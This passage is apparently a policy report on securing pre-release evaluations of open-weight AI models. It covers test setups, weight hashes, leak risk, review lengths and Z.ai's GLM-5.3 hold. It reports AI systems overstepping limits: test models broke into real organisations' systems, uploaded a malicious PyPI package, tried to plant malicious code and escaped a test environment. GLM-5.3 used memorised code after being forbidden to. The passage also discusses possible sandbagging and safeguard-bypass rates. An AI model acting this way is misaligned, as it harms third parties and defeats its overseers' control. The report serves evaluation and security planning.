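|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fine-tuning service | The weights | The developer, to supply the right model and not record the tests | Some staff support | Companies already sell such services |
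| Developer's premises | The weights | The developer with the tests, and visitors with what they see | Travel and supervision | Routine in other industries, little used for AI |
| Classified government facility | The weights and the tests | The government | Cleared staff and secure processors | US agreements provide for it |
| Evaluator's own copy | The tests | The evaluator's staff and security | Processors and strong security | Used for smaller models |
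| Protected hardware | The weights and the tests | The chip maker, usually a cloud company, and the authors of the code | Specialist engineering | Demonstrated for benchmarks |

A fine-tuning service is the easiest to set up. The evaluator uploads training examples, the developer's servers train a separate copy of the model, and the evaluator sends the test questions to that copy. The developer has to turn off any filter on harmful training data, or the evaluator can't imitate an attacker. The evaluator must also trust that nobody is recording the questions. Some developers promise certain customers to keep no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. When the creators of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3, they used a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off the company's servers.

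Evaluators who visit the developer can run white-box tests without the weights being sent anywhere. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use escorts, staff screening and supervised reading rooms for such inspections. The developer can issue temporary accounts, log what visitors do and ban wireless connections on their devices. It can also limit how much data leaves the test machines. If visitors could take away only 10 megabytes of results a day, copying the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take more than 220 years. But the evaluator's questions still run on the developer's machines, and a small organisation may struggle to send its specialists away for a month.

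At a classified facility, the developer gives the government a copy of the weights, and staff with security clearances test the model with questions they would never send to a company. Bucknall and colleagues propose a neutral intermediary that could similarly protect both sides' secrets. They warn that developers would have to give up some control and that the intermediary would need to be trustworthy and unbiased. A government that carries out cyberattacks is not obviously neutral when it holds a model that is good at hacking, and a foreign developer would be unlikely to give it one. Testing is mostly voluntary today, so developers can refuse terms they dislike. A badly designed legal requirement could instead give evaluators too much bargaining power and put the models' security at risk.

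An evaluator with its own copy of the weights can modify the model in any way and keep its tests private. Some outside testers of Apertus had their own copies, but outside evaluators rarely get copies of the strongest closed models. *Double Blind Evals* reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving an unencrypted copy of a frontier model to protect a benchmark.

The weights are then only as safe as the evaluator's systems. In May 2024, RAND published a scale for judging such systems in *Securing AI Model Weights*:

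| Security level | Whom the system should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those same states |

An evaluator should be at least as secure as the developer, because a thief will choose the easier target. A university laboratory or a small nonprofit would probably struggle to reach SL3, so a developer would be right not to give it a copy of a dangerous model.

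### Tests inside protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which encrypts the program's memory and shields it even from the owner of the machine. An evaluator and a developer who don't trust each other could both send their secrets there. Combining the designs in *Double Blind Evals* and in *Attestable Audits* by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) gives roughly this procedure:

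1. The evaluator writes its tests against a mock interface that behaves like the model's but contains no weights.
2. The hardware issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running, and both sides check that it is the program they agreed on.
3. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, each through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
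4. The program runs the tests and releases only the agreed results, with a signature. Schnabl and colleagues would put these in a public registry.

The developer and the evaluator still have to trust the companies that provide the service. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the commercial services as collaborations between hardware vendors and cloud operators, so a serious flaw at either could expose both the weights and the questions. The two sides also have to agree on what the program releases. If it releases the model's full answers, they may reveal the questions to the developer. If it releases only a score, the evaluator can't tell whether the model failed because the task was hard or because a tool broke.

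The technology is developing quickly. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes running language models in enclaves as "becoming operationally feasible". Its examples include a Microsoft service with a publicly verifiable list of the approved versions of the model and its software. But an early 2024 demonstration of enclaves for AI evaluation could only run benchmarks, revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator, and needed every party to be online at the same time.

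The restriction to benchmarks is a much bigger problem than revealing the architecture, which hardly matters if the developer is about to publish it. In a tampering test, the evaluator has to train the model, often on many processors, and adjust the attack after looking at early results. Protected hardware is therefore promising for testing a finished model with secret questions, but it can't yet replace a fine-tuning service or a visit.

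CAISI is studying this with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing on data that its owners won't share. The two signed a research agreement in March 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). They plan to evaluate AI systems with OpenMined's PySyft and later software, while keeping the data, models or benchmarks confidential. PySyft lets a researcher analyse information without seeing it.

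The agreement covers research and does not yet provide a service that developers can use for reviews. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards. Its examples of things to measure are effects on the workforce and productivity, and measuring those is very different from retraining a model to build weapons. The details will also determine whose secrets the software protects. Bucknall and colleagues note that one earlier proposal for such a system required the model's owner to read and approve all of the evaluator's code, which would protect the weights but reveal the test to the owner.

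### Models that reached outside systems

Even a trustworthy evaluator can lose control of the model it is testing. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had broken into real organisations' systems in six of those runs. All six involved test environments built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for leading developers. The prompts instructed the models to find hidden information on simulated networks and said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

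The six runs made up three incidents. In one scenario, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated company, found the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed.

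Several developers had similar incidents because they used Irregular. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) lists cases at OpenAI and Meta, a fourth at Anthropic, and a Google model that reached systems at three companies. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed isolation controls that were not configured for the tests and also mentioned time pressure. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes evaluations with thousands of simulations and a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours.

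Irregular puts the rate of such incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, an evaluation with 5,000 runs would still have a 39% chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). Monitoring is difficult because the models are supposed to be attacking something, so ordinary security software raises alarms at legitimate attacks too. The real incidents also often began only after hundreds of steps.

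Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape in any of its three incidents. The tests ran on infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems. An evaluator that kept the weights on the same network as its hacking exercises would lack that protection. A model that found a way from the exercise to the internet could expose the weights, perhaps just by leaving a password where a thief could find it. The evaluator should keep the weights on separate machines that exchange only text with the exercise.

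These precautions are still needed when a government laboratory does the testing or when the model is open-weight. MacCarthy notes that Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project during testing by UK AISI, and that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment but did not enter anyone else's systems.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test such models. (CISA is the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.) The agencies advise evaluators to expect that AI agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. They recommend using single-use machines where possible, limiting network access to an approved list of addresses and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. They also recommend looking for any channel through which someone could copy the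 weights, and testing the controls before relying on them. This advice usefully adds to RAND's scale, which mainly concerns outsiders or insiders trying to steal the weights.

Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests, according to Semafor. This makes tests less realistic, since real attackers use the internet, and a model without it may look less dangerous than it is. An evaluator can recover some realism by storing copies of the documents and software that an attacker would probably look up. If a model still seems to fail because it lacks internet access, the evaluator should report that as a reason to doubt a low score.

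### Matching the tested and published weights

A review is worth little if the developer submits one model and publishes another. Outsiders can't easily rule this out for a hosted model, because they never see the weights. Bucknall and colleagues hope that cryptographic guarantees will eventually solve the problem. For open weights, a standard tool already solves most of it.

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash either, so the evaluator can publish the hash while the weights are still secret.

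The evaluator calculates the hash of the weights file when testing starts and publishes it with a date. After the release, anyone can calculate the hash of the downloaded file and compare the two. If they match, the published weights are the tested ones.

A mismatch can occur without any cheating, because developers often split a large model into several files, store the weights in another number format or fix a late fault, and each of these changes the hash. The developer should therefore choose the release format before the review and record a hash for every file, including the configuration files, since one of these caused the invented tool answers in Apertus. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during a 20-day evaluation. If it does, the developer should record new hashes, and the evaluator should repeat the tests that the change could affect.

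With a fine-tuning service, the evaluator never handles the file, so the developer could provide the hash of one model while its servers run another. An enclave can prevent this by including the hash of the loaded weights in its signed statement. Without an enclave, the evaluator can save its training examples, settings and results, then repeat the fine-tuning on the published weights. The scores won't match exactly, because training is partly random, but the developer would have to explain a large difference. Knowing that anyone can repeat the test gives the developer a strong reason to supply the right model.

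### What a small evaluator needs

Most published guidance is written for evaluators with a reasonable amount of staff and money. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers outside evaluators advice agreed by nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI, a member of the network, expects the document to make different evaluators' results easier to compare. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft practices for measuring uplift, which is how much a model improves what people can do.

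A team of five biologists can't meet every standard or secure a data centre, but it may know more about one danger than anyone at the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, counts supplementing a company's expertise among the main uses of outside assessments. For an open-weight model, such a team should insist on at least these conditions:

- The developer provides a version without refusals and unfiltered fine-tuning on its own servers, so the team never has to guard the weights.
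- The developer records the hash of every file it intends to publish before testing starts.
- The team has at least 20 business days and a named engineer who can answer questions. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.
- The team divides its test questions into two comparable sets. It uses one on the developer's servers and keeps the other offline.
- If the model can run programs, it does so on single-use machines without internet access, and someone other than the person who set them up has tried to get out.

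Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the Irregular incidents shows that a developer can offer much more. Anthropic says the agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and gives METR access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

If the developer won't allow fine-tuning, the team can still test the model, but it should say that it has not tested what others could turn the model into. Once the weights are public, the team can check the hashes, rent processors, repeat its fine-tuning and test the model on the questions it kept offline. If the modified model does much better on those questions than it did on the first set, the developer may have trained the model to fail the questions the developer could see.

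## Leak risk and the length of the review

Evaluators learn more from a longer review, but the weights can leak on any day before it ends. The weights of several models have leaked while their developers were still restricting access. Other incidents that the press called leaks exposed only a login or a draft announcement, which developers can recover from much more easily.

### Weights that escaped

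In February 2023 Meta offered a language model called LLaMA to academics and other researchers. It approved them case by case under a research licence, according to VentureBeat. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. BitTorrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so there was no central copy for Meta to remove. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful model of its kind to have reached the public so far. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reported that someone proposed adding the link to LLaMA's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to mock the application process.

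Meta said it would continue its open research, according to Fortune (2023). In a June letter, two US senators asked the company how many researchers had received the weights, how it had vetted those researchers, and whether it had tried to track the copies or have them taken down (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). By then Meta was reportedly planning a version for commercial use, so the leak doesn't seem to have made the company more cautious.

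A similar leak that summer affected a model whose developer had already promised to publish it. Stability AI offered its image model SDXL 0.9 to researchers for a limited period and planned a full open release of version 1.0 in mid-July. Copies of 0.9 soon appeared on torrent sites. According to a timeline by Civitai (2023), a site for sharing image models, Stability AI opened the download to everyone on 9 July, with some restrictions. Two days later the company required applications again but accepted all of them. Civitai saw no official announcement, so it is unclear whether the leak prompted the change.

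In January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar language model on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The copy was quantized and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify a file's source. Mensch did not demand its removal, but suggested in a comment on the post that the user "might consider attribution".

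Someone with permission to use Mistral's model leaked it, and the same apparently happened with LLaMA. Better defences against hackers would not have prevented either leak. The public record also leaves out thefts by people who want to use a model privately, since they have no reason to post it. The best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026 didn't involve weights, but this is only weak evidence that weights have become safer.

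### Misused accounts and leaked information

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Project Glasswing, its early release of Claude Mythos Preview, to about 40 companies. A small group on Discord gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from details that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group then used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published the story. Anthropic found no evidence that the incident had affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

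The group could use the model, but no one has reported that it obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore still end the group's access and examine what it had done. OpenAI had a milder case when a menu in its coding tool, Codex, briefly offered some customers GPT-5.5 and other unreleased models. Some of them tried GPT-5.5 before the option disappeared, according to Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*.

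Account holders can also copy some of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. In September 2026 US agencies said that six Chinese companies had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). During a staged release, a rival could therefore imitate the hosted model and publish the imitation while the developer was still holding back the original.

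Leaked information about a model usually does less damage than leaked weights. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) found a draft announcement of Mythos that Anthropic had left in a public database. According to The Decoder, the draft called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, people noticed its pages on a model-sharing site and saved a configuration file, according to TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI's open-source AI model release is imminent*. OpenAI joked about the leak in a sample prompt on its launch page.

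Test findings can be more sensitive than either of these. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator's fine-tuning data and methods for getting past safeguards could help attackers. For an open-weight model, those materials remain useful after publication, so evaluators need to protect them for longer than the weights.

### What a leak costs when publication is planned

A leak does little harm if the reviewers would have approved the model. If the weights leak three weeks into a four-week review, the public gets them a week early. Defenders lose a week of preparation, and early users miss any fixes made in the last week, but most people will probably switch to the official version when it comes out.

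If the reviewers would have refused publication, a leak causes the harm that their refusal would have prevented. In the earlier example, testing prevented 10 of the 20 units of expected harm. A 2% chance of a leak before the decision reduces the harm prevented to 9.8 units, and a 21% chance reduces it to 7.9.

Even a review with a substantial risk of leaks can be worthwhile for a developer that would otherwise publish immediately, because the worst result is usually the publication that would have happened anyway. A leak can be somewhat worse than an official release, since attackers will use the stolen copy at once while law-abiding defenders may wait for permission. A developer that plans to keep its model closed takes a greater risk, because sending the weights to an evaluator increases a previously small chance of publication.

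A leak may also do more harm if the copy lacks safeguards. A version that simply doesn't refuse requests would save attackers little work, since they can soon make their own. A version that experts have spent weeks training to attack networks or make weapons is much more dangerous, because few attackers could produce it themselves. OpenAI made versions of gpt-oss with this kind of training and kept them private. Developers should guard these versions more closely than the original and delete them once nobody needs them for tests.

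### The chance of a leak

Suppose that each holder of the weights has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in any given week. This rate is invented, because the known cases are too few to estimate a real one. If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^(h × w), where h is the number of holders and w the number of weeks:

| Holders | 1 week | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
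| 5 | 0.5% | 2% | 6% | 23% |
| 20 | 2% | 8% | 21% | 65% |

If five holders have copies of the weights for four weeks, the chance of a leak is about 2%. With twenty holders over twelve weeks, it is about 21%. Evaluators who keep their copies after the reviewers refuse publication can still leak them, so evaluators should delete their copies as soon as the decision is final.

Independence means that a leak by one holder does not change the chance of a leak by another. Real holders often share suppliers, as several developers shared the testing company Irregular, so one breach could expose many copies at once. If each holder's own risk stays the same, shared suppliers make the combined chance of a leak lower than the table shows. In the extreme case, where all twenty holders could only leak together, the twelve-week figure would be about 1.2%.

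The assumption that all holders are equally careful is probably a bigger problem. One careless holder with a 2% chance of leaking the weights each week would have about a 22% chance of leaking them over twelve weeks, roughly the same as twenty careful holders combined. Removing the least secure evaluator may therefore reduce the risk more than shortening the review for everyone.

Holders are also easy to undercount. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across its approved companies, which numbered about 40. They had access to a hosted model, but the same counting problem applies to weights. If 50 employees of one organisation can copy the file, treating the organisation as a single holder with a 0.1% weekly leak risk may greatly understate the risk.

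### How long reviews have lasted

Developers have often given outside evaluators much less than a month. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected durations from system cards and evaluators' reports, with research help from Claude and some manual checks. The models were all closed. Combined with official recommendations, the figures give a rough guide to what fits into each length of review:

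| Window | Examples | Tests that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 8 days | UK AISI with Claude Opus 4.6 (3 working days); METR with GPT-4.5 (7 days); SecureBio with GPT-5.5 (8 days) | Existing benchmarks, known jailbreaks, questions to a version without refusals |
| 2 to 3 weeks | METR with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2 weeks) | Wider searches for dangerous answers, short fine-tuning runs on data the evaluator already has |
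| About 4 weeks | METR with GPT-5; the EU code's 20 business days; the US framework's 30 days | Tests designed for this model, repeated runs, several fine-tuning attacks with adjustments between them |
| About 3 months | The 90 days in the draft US order | Collecting specialist data, heavy retraining, trials with human volunteers |

The entries for prompting and custom tests are based on Charnock and colleagues, who say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or repeat failed tests. The entries for fine-tuning and for the three-month window are estimates. Computing time is rarely the main constraint, because an evaluator also has to find suitable training data, work out why an attack failed and try again.

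The EU and US periods are almost the same length, since 20 business days take four weeks and 30 calendar days contain about 21 or 22 working days. But they have different purposes. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. According to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, the US assessments cover offensive hacking ability. A review that also covered biology would need more time or more evaluators working at once, and more evaluators might mean more copies of the weights.

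Access time and testing time differed in METR's evaluation of GPT-5. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, spent three weeks on the evaluation and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so it had six days to respond. The developer of an open-weight model might need longer, so its review should include time for retraining and another round of tests.

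A very short review window can leave an evaluator with nothing useful to report. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before launch, and a second version on 26 January. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. This was better than running an easy test and presenting the result as reassuring.

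Outside testers have had longer access before. They began trying versions of GPT-4o about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. This doesn't establish that reviews have become shorter, because companies don't disclose how long many tests last and GPT-4o's testers worked on several unfinished versions. Testing unfinished versions still saves time, because evaluators can develop their attacks on a near-final model, then use a shorter window to repeat the important tests on the weights the developer will publish.

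### Pressure to finish early

The commercial case for a short review is strongest for developers whose models quickly become outdated. If an open model stays ahead of its rivals for four months, a four-week delay takes up a quarter of that period. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the US review could also hurt companies that depend on adopting new models early. Charnock and colleagues write that a longer evaluation also takes up more of the developer's staff time.

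Political pressure has also favoured shorter reviews. The draft US order would have made the 90-day review mandatory, but Trump cancelled a planned signing on 21 May 2026 over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", The Next Web reported.

By this calculation, the risk of leaks is only a modest additional reason to hurry, and reducing the number of copies is better than shortening the review. With five holders, cutting a review from four weeks to one lowers the chance of a leak from 2% to 0.5%, but leaves no time for most of the custom tests. Keeping all four weeks but giving only one evaluator a copy lowers it to 0.4%. The other evaluators could use the developer's servers or secure premises.

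Leaks are a stronger argument against reviews that last several months and involve many participants. Suppose that twenty holders working for twelve weeks would catch 70% of dangerous models, while five holders working for four weeks would catch 50%. Without leaks, the longer review would prevent 14 units of harm instead of 10. Allowing for leaks reduces these figures to about 11 and 9.8. The harm from eight more weeks of delay could easily exceed the remaining gain of 1.2 units.

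For a capable new model, a review of about four weeks with very few copies of the weights seems a reasonable starting point, with an extension if testers find something serious. A minor update may need only a week. A two-week delay, like Z.ai's before publishing GLM-5.3, would leave little time to design new tests.

### If the weights leak during the review

The senators' questions to Meta are a good starting point for a plan, because most of them are much easier to answer if a developer has prepared before the leak. The developer and evaluators should agree on these steps before anyone receives a copy:

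- The developer records where every copy is, which version it is and who can reach it. It also names someone who can suspend access at any hour.
- When a suspected copy appears, the developer checks its hash. A quantized copy, like the one leaked from Mistral, won't match, so the developer also needs a watermark or a set of prompts that the model answers in a recognisable way.
- The developer suspends other holders' access until it finds the source, and asks hosting platforms to remove the file, which at least slows its spread.
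- The evaluators immediately share what they know with the people who need to defend themselves, such as software makers whose products the model can attack.
- The evaluators finish the most important tests on a secure copy, because defenders now need the results more urgently.

If someone has only misused an account, the developer can close it, check the logs and continue the review. If test questions have leaked, the evaluators need to replace them before relying on new scores.

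After the weights leak, the developer still has to decide whether to publish the model officially. Publishing early makes sense if the evaluators have finished the main tests and found no serious danger. Users would then get a complete version from a trustworthy source instead of a file from a stranger. If the evaluators have found a serious danger, the developer should hold back the official version, because publishing it would bring the model to many people who would never look for a stolen copy.

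The release criteria should also say that a leaked copy of the model under review doesn't count as an existing model when reviewers calculate marginal risk. Otherwise the leak would make the official release look harmless, and an employee who wanted the model published could get it approved by posting the weights.

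## Whether delay gives defenders useful time

Defenders can repair the systems an unreleased model could attack while evaluators test it. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its hacking ability. Outsiders have tested the model extensively since then, so the release gives some idea of how much defenders gain from a short delay.

### The two-week hold

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which shares its base model with GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai had the model practise in controlled environments to get better at finding flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), the company was surprised by how much better the model also became at exploiting them.

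Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Meanwhile, customers could pay to use the model on Z.ai's servers, but the company reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users in a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

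Z.ai published these scores, with figures for its rivals:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding vulnerabilities, % | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws into attacks, average score | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved of 869, with 2 hours for each | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved of 869, with 6 hours for each | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

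GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models at finding flaws. It was well behind them at building attacks, though far ahead of Kimi K3, the strongest open rival. The comparison with the closed models is only approximate. The Italian company Noze, in *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, points out that Z.ai rescaled the "hours" in ExploitGym by each model's speed, so they don't measure actual time. Z.ai also doesn't list the closed models among those it ran itself on that test.

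### What the partners found

Z.ai's partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Chinese security firms such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). They used GLM-5.3 to search real software and found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. Some were in Android, Windows and macOS, and some were about 40 years old. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) counts 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical and high, a difference that matters to maintainers deciding what to fix first.

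Z.ai opened a website on launch day to disclose the flaws and was already claiming more than 2,400. The partners had therefore done most of the searching before the hold began, and maintainers could use the two weeks for repairs if they had received the reports. The most important missing number is how many flaws maintainers had fixed. Neither Axios nor SC Media gives it, and Z.ai's headline figure doesn't include it. Fixing 2,000 by the end of August would make the hold a considerable success, but if the total was only 100, most of the discoveries had not yet protected anyone.

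It can take a long time to get from finding a flaw to fixing it. An earlier Noze article, *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks*, notes that the paper introducing CyberGym reported 759 raw crashes, of which manual checking confirmed 9 as previously unknown vulnerabilities. Z.ai's partners had reportedly verified their findings, which would save maintainers much of this checking. But 2,436 flaws in 269 projects still average about nine per project, and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

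Z.ai also promised an "Open Source Shield" programme, in which it would audit selected projects and give their maintainers access to the model. This addresses a fair complaint about restricted releases, that small teams are usually the last to get the tools, but the programme could give them only limited help in a fortnight.

### Publication

Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. Noze gives the date as 25 August, which is probably when Z.ai created the Hugging Face page. The Hugging Face record for *GLM-5.3* shows that anyone could download the weights without applying for access, so "trusted access" now restricted only people who chose to use Z.ai's own service. Z.ai had said that its safeguards included screening requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Of these, only the trained refusals came with the download. The company acknowledged at launch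 that it couldn't control how people would modify or use the public model.

The GLM-5.3 licence closely follows the standard MIT licence, which is very permissive, and adds one condition. A company that sells access to models, and whose group earns more than $10 billion in any 12 months, must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, but none over a criminal group running its own copy.

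Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with 321 billion weights and the ordinary MIT licence. It seems to have done this before the hold on the larger model ended, since *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Flash's weights as public and the larger model's as still to come. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the larger model 94,403 times. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, has no cyber scores for Flash, so it is hard to judge how much the early release weakened the effect of the hold. The software developer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, took Flash's release to mean that everyone now had access to cheap models capable of dangerous hacking.

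Z.ai never published the criteria for ending the hold or said who approved the release. It announced the length of the hold before finishing its security assessments, and outsiders cannot tell what result would have made it wait longer. The framework Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI appeared in November, too late to serve as a public standard for this decision.

### Later assessments

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out, and judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out earlier in the process, on 23 July, before Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights. Kimi K3 did not run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 with their safeguards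 off. Defenders therefore learned before the release that Kimi K3 posed little new threat, but they had no such official result for GLM-5.3, where an early warning would have been much more useful.

Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, followed on 29 September. In it, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they accepted that it could also help defenders.

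Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers come to distrust open models. It also chose a comparison that favours hosted models, which keep their outer filters. jyn notes Anthropic's financial motive but still believes the company is right in this case. The bypass rates are more useful as evidence about the delay than about attackers, who could have removed the refusals anyway. Z.ai gave two reasons for waiting, one of which was to strengthen the safeguards, but the safeguards it published were weak.

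Organisations other than Z.ai's competitors have confirmed that GLM-5.3 is capable. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than twice that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with Z.ai's own figures. Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In those three, it moved from one compromised application to the internal network, coordinated several machines and wrote the tools it needed to extract the data. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks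 in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Irregular also found a reason to discount some scores for finding vulnerabilities. When it planted vulnerabilities in open-source code, the model drew on its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In other tests, the model kept doing this after Irregular explicitly forbade it. Scores should be discounted for attacks on new programs, where an attacker would not have that advantage, but not necessarily for attacks on popular open-source software, where an attacker might.

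There is less evidence of actual harm. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) summarises Nathan Lambert's argument that the case for banning open models is weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. This weakens the case only slightly, because less than six weeks had passed, and victims often learn how an attacker got in but rarely which model wrote the code.

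### How far open models trail closed ones

Defenders also have the time between the release of a capable closed model and the release of an open model that matches it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this gap "preparation time" for those with access to the closed model. It measures the gap in two ways, using GLM-5.2 as the leading open model.

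On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. These two results are the ends of UK AISI's estimate that GLM-5.2 is four to seven months behind the best closed models. UK AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer simulated networks to test on. The networks also have no active defenders, so the scores don't show how a model would do against a company that was watching for attacks.

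Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October study from the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The gap has not necessarily widened since GLM-5.2, because the estimate for that model came from another organisation, which uses different tests. The cyber lag is longer than the four-month general lag that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives for the first part of 2026, so defenders may have a little more time in cyber than the overall quality of open models suggests.

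UK AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview within five months, at least at building exploits. Blanco gives a comparison in which GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance.

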